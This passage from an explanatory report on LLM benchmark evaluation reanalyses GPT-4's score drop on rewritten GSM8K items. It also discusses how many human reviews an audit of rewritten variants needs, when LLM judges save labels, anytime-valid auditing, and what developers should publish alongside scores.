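In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 97.1% on one group of rewritten GSM8K items, compared with 100% on the seeds. The group contained 241 items, so the 2.9-point fall represents seven wrong answers. Ninety items were paraphrases, 90 had added noise, and 61 had altered details and new gold answers, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of answer-preserving edits alone.

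The 100% baseline is also artificial. The researchers kept only seeds that GPT-4 had solved, so its score could not go up. GPT-4 might well have missed a few of the same seeds on a second run.

Wrong gold answers could account for all seven errors, which make up 2.9% of the 241 items. In their own audit, the researchers found 110 of 115 variants (95.7%) valid. The 95% interval for the invalid share runs from about 2% to 10%, a range that includes 2.9%.

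The audit is even less informative about these 241 items, because only 15 of the 115 variants came from them. Even if all 15 were valid, up to 18% of the items they represent could be faulty (at 95% confidence).

The audit also covered only variants that ChatGPT had missed, about 50 of the 241. If between 2% and 10% of those 50 were faulty, one to five items would be faulty, enough to explain some of GPT-4's seven errors but not all of them. This estimate uses an error rate measured mostly on other datasets and other edits, and it leaves out any faulty item on which ChatGPT gave the recorded answer. The published results therefore can't rule out label error as the cause of GPT-4's lower score.

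ChatGPT's drop in the same group, from 91.3% to 79.3%, is easier to interpret because it amounts to about 29 items, and the audit's error rate would explain only one to five of them.

For GPT-4, someone could answer the question by reading the seven items. Reviewing failures is a quick way to explain a drop in score, but correcting the score also requires reviewing a sample of successes. Otherwise, answers that match wrong gold answers still count as correct.

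### How many variants people must review

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study how to estimate accuracy when people can check only some of a model's answers. They distinguish what the checked answers prove from what a random sample makes likely. The same arithmetic works for variants, with "valid" in place of "correct". If people review 200 of 1,000 variants and find 190 valid, the valid share of the full set must be between 19% and 99%, because the other 800 could all be invalid or all valid. A narrower range requires a random sample, and it would be likely rather than certain.

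For a simple random sample from a large set, the number of reviews needed is about

n = θ(1 − θ) / τ²

where θ is the valid share and τ is the standard error that the developer will accept. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. If 95% of variants are valid, estimating that share to within 2 points takes about 460 reviews, and to within 1 point about 1,800. A more cautious formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, makes no assumption about θ and requires about 4,600 reviews for a margin of 2 points. For a set as small as HARDEN's 200 items, people can simply read every variant.

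Dividing the items into groups and sampling from each can make the estimate more precise, but poorly chosen sample sizes can make it less precise. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews, the typical error was 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each group. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points. Variants could naturally be grouped by the kind of edit.

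A developer could also let an LLM judge check everything and use human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues compare the number of human labels that the two approaches need for the same precision. Let s be the share of valid items that the judge accepts and a the share of invalid items that it accepts. If judge calls are free and unlimited, direct review needs η times as many labels as the judge-based method:

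η = θ(1 − θ)(s − a)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]²

Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed only if η is above 1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, η was above 1 for only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model. On a similar test with images, it was above 1 for none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but η was only 0.25, so using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as direct review. When most answers are correct, a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly all of them, but its verdicts are then of little help in estimating how many are wrong.

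HARDEN's check does poorly by this standard. If 80% of variants are valid before the check, its error rates on the 21 FinQA pairs give an η of about 0.38. Estimating the valid share through the check would then take about 2.6 times as many human labels as reviewing variants directly. These error rates are very uncertain, and the check can still be useful for removing faulty variants.

Reviewers may also want to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, but an ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if they check the results repeatedly and use them to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the review ends. Its method is more likely to send an item to a person when the human label is hard to predict. Every item has some chance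 of review, and the method weights each label by the inverse of that chance so that favouring uncertain items doesn't bias the result.

On a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the method needed about 870 labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. But a simple random sample with its size fixed in advance would need at most about 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width. The option to stop at any time therefore requires many more labels, and a developer who can choose the sample size beforehand may not need that option.

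### What to publish with the scores

Readers can tell these explanations apart only if developers publish more than the two scores. A report on rewritten items should include:

- scores on the seeds and variants from fresh runs, item by item, with the model's reasoning settings;
- the number of seeds that changed, the number of variants generated, and how many each check rejected;
- the average score of all variants that passed the checks, beside the score of the ones the search selected;
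- scores on the same seeds with neutral text of equal length;
- the models that guided the search, and scores for models from other families that did not;
- how reviewers drew the audit sample, how many variants they read, and how many were faulty for each kind of edit, with an interval;
- how many planted faults the reviewers caught, and how many sound variants they rejected;
- the range of possible accuracy on valid items, calculated from the upper end of the audit's interval for e;
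- the variants themselves, with their seeds, gold answers and the model's responses, or a random sample if the developer needs to keep the set private.
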